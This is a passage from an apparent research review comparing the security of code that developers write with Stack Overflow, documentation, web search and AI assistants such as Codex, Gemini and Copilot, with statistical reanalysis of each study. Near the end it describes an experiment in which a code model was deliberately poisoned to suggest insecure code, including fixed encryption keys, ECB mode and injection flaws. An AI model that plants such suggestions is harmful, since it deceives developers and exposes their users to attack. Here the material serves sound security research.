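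The exact percentages depend on the group sizes, which the 2017 article reports slightly inconsistently. Its text lists 14 people in the Stack Overflow group, but 35 functional solutions make 67% only if there were 13. In that case, the free-choice group would have had 14 people instead of 13. The table covers both possibilities.

| Source | Tasks assigned | Functional and secure | Functional but insecure | Not functional |
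|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 52–56 | 18 (32–35%) | 17 (30–33%) | 17–21 (33–38%) |
| Documentation | 52 | 18 (35%) | 3 (6%) | 31 (60%) |
| Books | 56 | 27 (48%) | 10 (18%) | 19 (34%) |
| Free choice | 52–56 | 19 (34–37%) | 10 (18–19%) | 23–27 (44–48%) |

Only the book group stands out in the column for functional and secure code, and its result could be due to chance. It leads the Stack Overflow group by 14 to 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way if we treat all the tasks as independent. The true margin of error is probably wider, because each person did four tasks.

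Stack Overflow users still produced 17 working but insecure solutions, nearly six times as many as the documentation group, and a company might release such code because it works. Someone who cares mainly about keeping vulnerable code out of apps would therefore choose the documentation. But the recount undermines the stronger claim that the documentation helped more people reach a secure solution within the time allowed.

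The results with more time are harder to predict. A developer at work who hasn't solved a problem after half an hour usually keeps going, so many of the 31 unfinished tasks would have ended in working code, secure or not. Suppose the documentation group had finished 14 more, matching Stack Overflow's 35. If all 14 solutions had been insecure, both groups would have had 18 secure solutions out of 35. If half had been secure, the documentation group would have had 25 out of 35, or 71%. The documentation group therefore seems likely to have kept some advantage, unless the unfinished tasks were much harder to solve securely than the finished ones.

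That is possible, because the functional solutions aren't a random sample of the tasks. The people who wrote working code from the documentation alone may have been stronger programmers, or they may have finished mainly the tasks where the secure solution is also the easy one. A regression on the functional solutions cannot fully correct for this, because it includes no data on how secure the missing solutions would have been.

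### Why documentation users got stuck

The researchers' observations help to explain the two kinds of failure. Participants in the documentation and book groups could often say correctly what a secure solution had to do, and some even sketched it in pseudocode. But they couldn't turn the idea into Android code, or didn't know where in the app to put it. Several people in the Stack Overflow group found plenty of code but no explanation of the concepts behind it.

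Over the four tasks, people in the Stack Overflow group also made more searches than those in the documentation group (an average of 23, compared with 15) and opened more different pages (53, compared with 35). Acar and colleagues suggest that this was because people using the documentation often browsed the table of contents instead of searching, and people on Stack Overflow more often landed on an unhelpful page and started again.

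Only four participants used the word "secure" or "security" in a search: two in the free-choice group and one each in the Stack Overflow and documentation groups. Many searched for the text of an error message instead, and usually found a snippet that removed the error.

Some participants who used the snippet knew it was insecure. One said, "I know this is a very bad idea," and used it anyway. Another said that nobody should do this in a real app, then did it in the experiment's app. These cases lower b, the chance that a developer writes secure code after insecure advice, even though the developers recognised the advice as bad. Such behaviour may be more common in a laboratory, where an insecure app harms no one.

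Participants in the free-choice group, who could use any source, started every attempt with Google, the browser's homepage, and made 21 searches on average. All of them opened the official documentation, and all but one visited Stack Overflow. For most of them, the documentation made up 50% to 85% of the pages they visited outside Google, and Stack Overflow 10% to 40%.

Although they read the documentation so much, their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. The researchers noticed that participants spent some time with the documentation but, as the time limit approached, often took their code from Stack Overflow, usually by copying and pasting a snippet. This may partly explain the results, and it means that a count of page visits would have been a misleading measure of where their code came from.

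Free-choice participants were also allowed to use the two books that the book group had done well with, but only one participant did. Only 6 of the 14 people assigned to books had ever used one while programming, whereas all the Stack Overflow users had used that site before and 10 of the 13 documentation users had used their documentation before. Being unable to use a search engine may explain some of the documentation group's difficulty. In that group, 92% believed they would have done better with other resources, but so did 79% of the Stack Overflow group and 93% of the book group.

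### The threads that participants read

Together, the Stack Overflow and free-choice groups opened 139 Stack Overflow threads, and the researchers judged 41 of them relevant to the tasks. Of the relevant threads, 35 contained a useful answer, 20 contained code that a developer could paste in, and 12 discussed the security implications of a solution.

Of the 20 threads with ready-made code, ten offered only insecure code, seven offered only secure code and three offered both. Just three of the ten with only insecure code explained the danger. The other seven offered working code with no mention of what was wrong with it.

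The external links in the Stack Overflow threads were better than the code, with secure links in 23 threads and insecure ones in six. Participants in the free-choice group could follow these links, but those restricted to Stack Overflow could not, which may have made the site look somewhat less useful for security than it is in practice.

Threads with secure code had a median of 145 votes, compared with 14 for those with insecure code, but with so few threads the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Threads that discussed security had significantly more votes than those that didn't (p = 0.03). These results are a little more encouraging than those of Chen and colleagues, who later found in a much larger sample that votes were no guide to security.

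The summary in *You Get Where You're Looking for* is bleaker, reporting that 25% of the 139 threads were helpful and 17% contained secure snippets. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. The 35 useful threads are 25% of all 139, but the seven threads with only secure code are 17% of the 41 relevant threads and 5% of all 139. The 5% figure counts threads about other subjects, though, and those are hardly evidence of bad security advice.

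These counts put s between 0.35 and 0.5 for the threads with code, depending on how one treats the three mixed threads. The secure share of the Stack Overflow group's functional solutions was 0.51, which is about what we would expect if developers simply used whatever they found, but a group that relied less on what it found could have produced the same share. With s = 0.5, developers who nearly always followed the advice (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) would give 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Developers who more often repaired insecure advice but also more often spoiled secure advice (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) would give 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because Acar and colleagues did not report which thread each solution came from.

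The original study also analyzed 200,000 apps from Google Play. Of these, 93.6% used at least one of the functions that participants had used in the laboratory, so the tasks were not unusual. Many of the participants' mistakes also appeared in the apps. Those mistakes might have come from Stack Overflow, as the researchers suggest, or from somewhere else.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Experiments of this kind began to include AI assistants in 2023. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang et al., 2023) compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow in an experiment with 44 computer science students. Each student worked on one of six general programming tasks for up to an hour and could use only the assigned source. The researchers recorded the students' screens to check that they followed this rule.

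The assignment had two steps. The researchers first used a questionnaire about courses, experience and past projects to give harder tasks to stronger students. They then randomly divided the students on each task between ChatGPT (23 people in total) and Stack Overflow (21). This avoids comparing strong students with weak ones on the same task, but it left only three to five people per source and task. Their individual scores out of 100 show how thin the evidence is:

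| Task | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Find the longest matching string | 0, 80, 80, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Find the longest rising and non-rising sequences | 2, 2, 5, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Count prime numbers | 5, 40, 40 | 5, 5, 35 |
| Read text from images | 10, 78.1, 80.5 | 0, 0, 82.3 |
| Debug an algorithm for rectangles | 0, 90, 90, 100 | 90, 90, 90 |
| Debug a program that classifies wines | 45, 60, 80 | 55, 80, 100 |

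The ChatGPT group did better on the three algorithm tasks, averaging 38.7 against 5.0 for the Stack Overflow group. Much of that gap comes from the first task, on which everyone using Stack Overflow scored zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow is better for debugging, with 84.2 against ChatGPT's 65.9, but its lead on the rectangle task depends on one student in the ChatGPT group who scored zero. Without that score, the ChatGPT group would have averaged 93 on the task, above Stack Overflow's 90. Liu and colleagues call several of these differences significant but report no statistical test.

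The tasks also favoured ChatGPT. The algorithm tasks were puzzles like those on programming practice sites, and students complained that Stack Overflow had too few relevant answers. Acar and colleagues had guarded against this problem by checking that each of their sources contained a solution. Without such a check, participants may score low only because their source lacks the advice they need.

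Still, some of what the students did is relevant to security advice. All the ChatGPT users submitted code that ran, while 6 of the 21 Stack Overflow users did not. On the algorithm tasks, the ChatGPT group got a first program running much earlier, then generally spent longer correcting it before it passed a test. The tests gave them a reason to keep correcting their code, but a program that stores passwords as bare MD5 hashes runs correctly and passes every functional test, so nothing would prompt a developer to fix it.

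The students also rated ChatGPT as more helpful, with an average of 4.0 out of 5 against 2.5 for Stack Overflow, although wrong or outdated answers were by far their most common complaint about ChatGPT. The study does not show whether they would also notice security mistakes, because none of the six tasks involved security and the researchers did not score security.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues don't name the version of ChatGPT they used, but they say it couldn't search the web.

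### ChatGPT against web search

*Google it or ask ChatGPT?* (2026) reports a University of Haifa experiment that is closer to security, but it examined how much information developers would disclose to each source. The researchers divided 36 software developers into two groups for a set of coding tasks. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used web search, including Google and simulated Stack Overflow queries. The researchers then interviewed participants about their reasons for what they disclosed.

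Developers using ChatGPT shared data more often than those using web search. The interviews suggested that developers' perceptions, outside constraints, and the features of the technology influenced sharing. The technology matters because a search engine works well with a few keywords, whereas a chatbot can fit its answer to a developer's program only if the developer shares some of the code.

This is an access effect on security, but it concerns what leaves the company, such as confidential code. It does not show whether the advice or the finished programs were secure. A developer could disclose nothing and still copy an insecure snippet, or paste in an entire file and receive excellent advice. Sharing more code may even improve the advice by adding context, while also exposing more confidential information.

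Neither experiment can therefore show whether ChatGPT users write more or less secure code than people using the older sources. The experiments also did not give both groups the same advice, which testing the effect of the source would require.

### A security chatbot against web search

*Conversational DevBots for Secure Programming* (Tony, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) is the closest precedent that measured security. It tested the SKF chatbot, which predates ChatGPT and answers questions about vulnerabilities from a fixed collection of descriptions, solutions and code examples. The chatbot recognises keywords in a question and looks up the matching entry, so it is not an AI assistant built on a language model.

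Fifteen participants, mostly master's students, each repaired two marked vulnerabilities in a Java web application. One let attackers insert commands into a database query, and the other let them run their own scripts in a visitor's browser. Each participant could use the chatbot for one repair and only web search for the other, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and sources. The experiment therefore had a within-subjects design, unlike the others in this section.

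With web search, seven of the 15 participants repaired the vulnerability completely, compared with three using the chatbot. Including partial repairs, which were correct but lacked a necessary library, the totals were 11 and 9. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions from these differences. An omission can also explain them, since one participant pointed out that the chatbot's answers left out the libraries its fixes needed.

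Participants viewed the chatbot more favorably than these results suggest. Twelve of the 15 said it helped them understand the vulnerability better than an internet search did, and eight preferred it for finding the fix. One called its information trustworthy but went elsewhere for the specific Java code. This participant seems to have trusted the chatbot more but used its code less, so measuring trust in a source is a poor substitute for measuring whether developers use what it provides.

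Nine of the 15 participants in the chatbot condition also used other resources, and five of those nine said the chatbot had answered all their questions. In practice, the experiment compared web search with a mixture of the chatbot and other sources.

### The missing comparison

A non-exhaustive search of preprints and the wider web found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that assigned developers to an AI assistant, Google or Stack Overflow and then scored the security of their code. Several recent studies are similar in some respects.

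Education researchers have compared the same sources without looking at security. In *Web vs. LLMs*, Kumar, Prol and colleagues (2025) studied how computing students learn with web search and with language models. *Examining Undergraduate Students' Thinking Processes and Programming Performance When Using Web Search*, a conference presentation from April 2026, compared a group using ChatGPT with one using Google. The ChatGPT group alternated more often between formulating questions and refining solutions.

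Naiakshina, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied privacy, a related subject, in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*. They had 30 developers look for privacy problems in a scenario using their own knowledge, the web and an AI assistant. The web pages were often too complex. The assistant's answers were clear and tailored to the user, but missed problems specific to the scenario. Every developer used all three sources on the same scenario, so what they learned from one could carry over to the next.

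Two recent experiments examine code security but vary only developers' access to AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) compares developers repairing vulnerabilities with and without a language model. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compares developers using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, participants could use the web in both conditions. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) also allowed this in *Rocks Coding, Not Development*, a general programming experiment with 109 participants, because developers normally look things up and copy code online. But this design compares the web alone with the web plus an assistant, and a developer in the second group may still take the decisive line of code from Stack Overflow.

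Acar's design would avoid this, and it could be repeated with an AI assistant as a fifth condition. Developers in the new group would probably not get stuck as the documentation group did, because an assistant can turn a correct idea into code and put it in the right place. If nearly all their solutions worked, the share of working solutions that were secure would be close to the share of all tasks solved securely.

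Keeping the other groups away from AI would be harder than it was in 2016. *ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten advanced students changed unfamiliar code, five of them without AI. The rules barred those five from using the AI-written overviews in web search, but one student opened such overviews twice by mistake. The researchers kept the student in the study because the student had only skimmed the text and didn't seem to find it helpful. In a security task, skimming could be enough to pick up the word "Argon2".

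## Experiments that give or withhold an AI assistant

Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments that gave an AI assistant to some developers and withheld it from others. In all the experiments below, the developers without an assistant could still use the web, including Google, Stack Overflow and official documentation. The experiments therefore compare AI assistants with these older sources, although the researchers were asking whether AI assistants make code more or less secure.

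Because the developers with AI had the web too, the size of the difference depends on how many of them relied on the assistant. Let u be the share who take the security-relevant part of their code from the assistant, and assume that the rest do as well as the control group. Then

difference between the groups = u × (P_AI − P_web)

where P_AI and P_web are the chances of secure code for people who rely on the assistant and for people who rely on the web. If those who rely on the assistant write secure code 20 percentage points less often, but only half the group relies on it, the experiment will show a gap of 10 points. If everyone stops searching once they have an assistant, the experiment in effect compares AI alone with the web.

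### Three early experiments

The first three experiments used Codex, a family of OpenAI models that powered early versions of GitHub Copilot. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. C leaves memory management to the programmer, and small mistakes can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 submitted code, split evenly between two groups. Only one group saw suggestions from the model code-cushman-001, which appeared as grey text in the editor and could be accepted or ignored. Both groups could use anything on the internet, and the instructions gave Google and Stack Overflow as examples. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the control group's searches would have led almost entirely to the older sources.

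Sandoval and colleagues chose 10% as the largest increase in critical bugs they would tolerate with AI, then tested whether they could rule out anything larger. They could for code that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold for code that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). The AI group's measured rate of severe bugs per line was up to 22% lower than the control group's. The result is often summarised as "at most 10% more critical bugs with AI", but the 10% is the chosen limit, not a measured increase.

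The choice to count bugs per line strongly affects the comparison. The AI group wrote more lines and got 204 functions to compile, compared with 139 in the control group. The AI group had 451 severe bugs in total and the control group 290, a difference of 56%, mainly because the AI group finished more of the program. Per compiling function, the groups were nearly equal, with 2.21 severe bugs in the AI group and 2.09 in the control group, or about 6% more for AI users. The count per function seems the fairest of the three for a program of fixed size.

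The researchers also traced where the AI group's bugs came from. Students wrote 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions. Since the students wrote 60% of the lines, the suggestions were about as buggy as their own code. For one mistake, which leaves the program using memory it may already have freed, they tracked each student's file over time. Twenty-four students in the AI group submitted code with this bug, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing it, accepted five, and submitted a program with four instances of the bug.

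Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They randomly assigned 47 people, mostly students, to work with AI (33) or without it (14). Everyone had a web browser. The AI group also had a separate window to question codex-davinci-002, a more capable model than Sandoval's, and copy its answers. The researchers told everyone that the problems were security-related and gave them up to two hours for six short tasks. They later dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

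The counts below follow from the percentages that Perry and colleagues published. "Secure" means free of security mistakes, so partly secure answers don't count.

| Task | Secure, AI and web | Secure, web only | Secure among functional solutions, AI and web | Secure among functional solutions, web only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 7 of 22 (32%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
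| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 17 (47%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The AI group did worse on the first four tasks, whether we count all answers or only those that worked. This result still holds when all tasks are counted, unlike the Stack Overflow result in the previous section.

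The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Perry and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for security training, student status and programming experience. Across all five tasks, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but with p = 0.056. The effect on encryption (p = 0.018) missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 the researchers had set because they were running several tests. The paper's significant results come from simpler tests without these adjustments, such as the one showing that AI users more often submitted insecure encryption (p = 0.017).

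One of these simpler results is also doubtful. According to the text, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group (one of 14) wrote code for the database task that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command (p = 0.041). But in the results table, three of the 14 control participants (21%) are in that category, and only this number is consistent with the table's other categories. With three instead of one, the difference would not be significant (p ≈ 0.3).

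Still, participants' behavior suggests how an assistant could make things worse for people who also have the web. The model's code often used libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. People who copied that code might have missed the warning, which they could have seen if they had found the library by reading its documentation. On the folder task, the people who succeeded generally either already knew the necessary check or found it by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with AI searched less.

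The AI group also rated its own answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Within that group, people with insecure answers to the folder task gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. Only four people in the AI group solved this task securely, so the 1.5 average is very uncertain. Wary users may have caught the assistant's mistakes, or people may have lost trust after seeing it fail, since the researchers asked for the ratings after each task.

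Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, used a within-subjects design. Each of their 25 participants, nearly all students, solved one C problem with Copilot and another without it, with an hour for each. In both conditions, participants could consult any resource except other code generators, and the researchers told them to write secure code. One problem was a sign-in function, and the other, which proved harder, was a function that processed a file of transactions.

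The security score was the percentage of possible vulnerability types that a functional solution avoided. On the easier problem, which involved sign-in, the median score was 81.8% both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54.2% with Copilot and 41.7% without. The claim that Copilot helps only with harder problems is based on this difference, which wasn't significant (p = 0.36). On average, Copilot users' solutions had about 0.8 fewer vulnerability types out of 12 on the harder problem and 0.4 more out of 11 on the easier one. Of the 17 people who completed both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it.

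Asare and colleagues suggest that people under pressure stopped thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stayed as secure as before. Participants did edit a smaller share of accepted suggestions on the harder problem (17%, compared with 22%). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect itself is weak.

### Why the early results differ

All three control groups could use the web, so the permitted sources can't explain much of the disagreement. But the groups had very different amounts of time to use it. Sandoval's students had two weeks, while Perry's participants had an average of about 20 minutes per task. With so little time, an assistant may replace web searches instead of adding to them.

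The type of task probably matters more. Sandoval and Asare used only C, and most of Perry's evidence against AI comes from Python and JavaScript. Perry's one C task gave mixed results, but participants never directly copied the assistant's code for it, partly because the model kept answering in other languages. In the formula above, u was close to zero, so this task could hardly have shown an effect of relying on the assistant.

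How the assistant's interface affects security depends on the task. Sandoval's assistant suggested at most 64 tokens at a time, usually a few lines, so the students still decided how the program would work. Perry's assistant could write a whole function, including the choice of library and encryption method. For encryption, that choice can determine whether the result is secure. In a C program, security depends more on many small checks, and a suggestion for the next few lines can get some of them right and others wrong.

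Asare and colleagues consider the different tools the main reason for the disagreement. The capability of the model does not seem decisive, though, since Perry's participants had a stronger model than Sandoval's but did worse relative to their control group. The tool may still matter because of how it presents its suggestions.

Differences in scoring make the results even harder to compare. Sandoval counted bugs per line, Perry put each answer into a category such as secure or insecure, and Asare calculated the share of vulnerability types that a solution avoided. A program with one fatal mistake could do well on Sandoval's and Asare's measures but fail on Perry's. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement in this literature to inconsistent methods.

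Chance may explain some of the remaining differences. Perry's control group had 14 people, so its 43% rate of secure encryption is compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 67%. Asare's results are compatible with a moderate benefit, a moderate harm or no effect. The three experiments therefore disagree less than their titles and summaries suggest. The best reading is that Codex probably made code less secure when students in a hurry did short cryptography and web tasks, and had no clear effect on longer C programs.

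### Free and paid Gemini

The largest of these experiments, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (March 2026), includes password storage. The researchers hired freelance developers through Upwork to write part of a Python web application where users could register, log in, and add or delete links on a personal list. One group used no AI, one used free Gemini, and one used the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Everyone could consult any other resource. Of the 159 people in the analysis, 90 used official documentation and 84 used Stack Overflow. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security but did not tell them that the study was comparing AI tools.

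The researchers scored only the 138 functional solutions. Each earned one point for storing passwords securely, which required a salt and a modern scheme such as bcrypt or Argon2. It earned another point for each of four other weaknesses it avoided: SQL injection; cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser; cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes the user's browser send a request the user didn't intend; and failing to check input properly.

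| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional solutions | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Mean security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The researchers conclude that total scores did not differ significantly among the three groups (overall test, p = 0.077). The comparison between paid Gemini and no AI had p = 0.025 in the regression table, but p = 0.065 after adjustment for multiple comparisons. These results are weak evidence for a small benefit and don't show that there is none.

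The total score also doesn't show the large difference in password storage between the Gemini groups and the control group. Better password storage accounts for 0.23 points of the free group's 0.26-point lead over the control group, and 0.20 of the paid group's 0.45-point lead. In the two Gemini groups combined, 17 of 91 functional solutions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 of 47 without AI. The paper reports no test of this difference, but a simple chi-squared test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.006, or about 0.03 after correcting for the choice among five weaknesses.

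Among everyone in the analysis, 28 of 53 people (53%) without AI submitted a solution that both worked and stored passwords securely, compared with 34 of 53 (64%) with free Gemini and 40 of 53 (75%) with paid Gemini. Counting everyone cuts free Gemini's lead over the group without AI from 23 points to 11, because fewer of its users submitted working code. Paid Gemini's lead grows slightly, from 20 points to 23.

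These groups may not be fully comparable. The study was completed by 189 people, but the researchers excluded 30 for using the wrong tools: 7 from the group without AI, 14 from the free group and 9 from the paid group. Excluding people after assignment can make groups differ even if they were similar at the start. The researchers also had to rely on participants to report which tools they had used. Most of the group without AI said they would have liked help from one, so some may have used one without admitting it. That would make the groups look more alike than they should.

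Programming experience also helped. In the regression table, each additional standard deviation of experience, or about five years, multiplied the odds of earning a point by 1.23. One sentence in the paper's text gives 1.43, but the table is more reliable because another sentence also reports a 23% increase.

Previous security experience had no significant overall effect on scores. Without AI, people with and without security experience had almost the same average score (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, people without security experience averaged 2.68, compared with 2.00 for those with it. The researchers suggest that inexperienced people may have followed Gemini's suggestions more closely. Doing so helps when the suggestions are better than what the developer would have written alone. But the paid group had only 19 functional solutions from people without security experience.

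Some participants also got poor advice. One reported that the code Gemini first gave for registration and login stored passwords as plain text. This developer knew about password storage and checked the code at each step, so the mistake was easy to catch. A developer with less knowledge might have submitted the code unchanged.

### Copilot on two Java tasks

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 44 professional freelancers, which followed up the team's earlier tests of GPT-4. Each freelancer completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. They could use all of Copilot's features, including chat, and had web access in both conditions. The researchers told participants that their solutions would be evaluated for both correctness and security. They recorded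 participants' screens and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the no-AI task.

The first task was to open an encrypted TLS connection to a server. The second was to have an app count a user's unread emails using OAuth, a protocol that lets the app access the user's Google account without learning their password.

On the harder task, OAuth, 20 of 22 people with Copilot submitted functional code, compared with 10 of 22 with the web alone (p = 0.007). The average time for that task was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without it. Everyone completed the TLS task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it.

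No solution in either condition was fully secure. On the TLS task, nobody checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. Nineteen of the 22 people without AI and 18 of the 22 with Copilot also allowed outdated versions of the protocol or failed to specify a version. Two people without AI and one with Copilot accepted any certificate. On the OAuth task, every solution in both conditions lacked several recommended protections.

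Everyone in both conditions failed the yes-or-no measure of full security, so that measure can't show whether Copilot made a difference. The counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they barely differed. But for several of these mistakes the rate was also 100% in both conditions, so an improvement would have appeared only if Copilot had led at least some people to add a protection that nobody else included.

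Developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven of the 44 mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. Of the remaining two, one asked for a security review of a working OAuth solution, received relevant recommendations, and submitted the code without following them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer accepted any certificate, and Copilot corrected this only after the developer asked it to check the code again.

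After the experiment, the researchers reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the TLS version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. On the OAuth task, it gave some relevant warnings but missed several of the weaknesses. Participants could therefore have gotten some better advice by asking for it, but most never did. This limits what the experiment can show about the assistant, because the results depend on what people asked as well as on what the model could provide.

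Few participants recognised that their code was insecure. On the TLS task, three people without AI and one with Copilot said so. On the OAuth task, five without AI and two with it did. The difference was in the same direction as Perry's finding that AI users were overconfident, but it was not significant. People who had only the web also badly misjudged their code's security.

### Repairing vulnerable code

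*Helpful or Harmful?*, from June 2026, extends the comparison to repairing existing code, but so far it consists of a plan and a small pilot. The researchers plan to have 60 freelancers each fix two vulnerable Python programs with an AI assistant and two without it. Participants will have web access throughout and will have to find the vulnerabilities themselves. In this crossover design, different groups will use AI for different programs, so every program will be repaired both with and without it.

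The study's most useful feature is a second set of security tests that participants never see. A developer can sometimes pass the visible tests by changing a single line without fixing the underlying weakness. The researchers call this a fake fix and run the hidden tests on the final submission to detect it. They expect fake fixes to be more common with AI.

The pilot results went slightly the other way. Eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs with GPT-4o mini and 16 without AI. Eight of the AI-assisted repairs passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the others. There were two fake fixes without AI and none with it. These differences are far too small to mean much, and GPT-4o mini was a small model, and old by 2026. Students also ran out of time on many repairs, so the researchers have extended the limit from 20 minutes to 30.

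The pilot also showed how hard it is to control which sources people use. One participant used a model installed on their own computer instead of the one provided. The researchers will disable copying and pasting in the condition without AI to discourage participants from using it. But this will also prevent them from pasting code from Stack Overflow, which is how many developers normally use the site. If participants with AI then do better, part of the difference could be due to the web being harder to use for the other group.

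Google's AI-written summaries may also contaminate the web-only condition in the newer experiments, which would reduce the measured difference between the conditions.

### What the differences could mean

| Experiment | Participants | With AI | Without AI | Security results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | code-cushman-001 in the editor, plus the web | Web | Similar; fewer severe bugs per line with AI, slightly more per function |
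| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 in a separate window, plus the web | Web | Less secure with AI on four of five tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot (Codex), plus any resource except other code generators | Any resource except code generators | No significant difference |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Free or paid Gemini, plus any non-AI resource | Any non-AI resource | No significant difference in total score; better password storage with AI |
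| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot (GPT-4o), plus the web | Web | No fully secure solution in either condition |
| *Helpful or Harmful?* (pilot) | 8 doctoral students | GPT-4o mini, plus the web | Web | 8 of 16 repairs secure with AI, 7 of 16 without |

All these experiments measure an access effect, but none can separate it into a content effect and a source effect. In the password results for Gemini, for example, about 60% of the functional solutions written without AI stored passwords securely, compared with 81% of those written with Gemini. In the formula from the first section, the 60% could come from s = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.15. The 81% could then come from raising only s, to 0.88, which would be a pure content effect, or from raising only b, to 0.68, which would mean that developers caught far more of the bad advice when it came from Gemini.

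The first explanation seems more likely. If Gemini had made people more careful in general, we would expect fewer cases of request forgery and improper input checks as well, but these hardly changed. However, developers may be careful only about the weaknesses they know about. Many participants mentioned taking steps against SQL injection, while only four mentioned request forgery.

A third possibility is that part of Gemini's advantage comes from reaching people who would not have searched. The formula doesn't cover this because it assumes that everyone receives some advice. A developer with only the web may write the login code from memory and never look up password storage. An assistant asked for a login function has to include some way of storing the password, so its answer contains security advice whether or not the developer wanted any.

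Perry's results go in the other direction but are just as ambiguous. AI users may have written less secure code because Codex gave worse advice than the web, or because they checked its answers less carefully than they would a Stack Overflow thread. Their greater confidence fits both explanations, since a bad answer from any source can look convincing.

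## Experiments that fix the advice or change only its label

Researchers can also decide for themselves what advice developers see. One way is to plant it: everyone who uses a source gets the same insecure suggestion, and the researchers count how many people submit secure code anyway. When all the advice is insecure, s is zero, and the formula from the first section shrinks to

P(secure code) = b

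Planting only secure advice would measure a in the same way. Planting a suggestion sets s exactly, whereas the experiment that re-ranked Google's results only shifted it.

An experiment that plants advice in one source measures b for that source only. To find a source effect, researchers also have to show the same advice to other people as coming from a different source, so that differences in content can't explain a difference in the results. Each experiment below does half of this. Some plant insecure advice, but only in an AI assistant. Others show the same code under a human or an AI label, but ask people to review it instead of using it in their own programs.

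### A chatbot that suggests insecure code

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave three short Python tasks to 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten had a chatbot-like tool that wrote code from a description in English, ten had a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and ten had only the web. The researchers had altered the model behind both tools so that it would suggest insecure code for these tasks. They didn't tell participants about the alteration or the real purpose of the study.

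The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers with AES, fetch student records from a database, and find a website's IP address by running a system command. The tools' suggestions for the encryption task contained two mistakes, a fixed key and ECB mode. The database suggestion was open to SQL injection, and the IP address suggestion was open to command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command on the computer.

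The table shows how many people's code contained each mistake. The numbers in brackets are those who got it by accepting the tool's suggestion.

| Mistake | Chatbot-like tool | Completion tool | Web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

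People using the chatbot-like tool accepted 33 of 40 insecure suggestions, compared with 13 of 40 for those using the completion tool. Oh and colleagues report p < 0.0005 for this difference, but their test statistic matches one that treats all 80 outcomes as independent, even though each person contributed four. Comparing each person's total instead gives p ≈ 0.003, so the difference is still significant.

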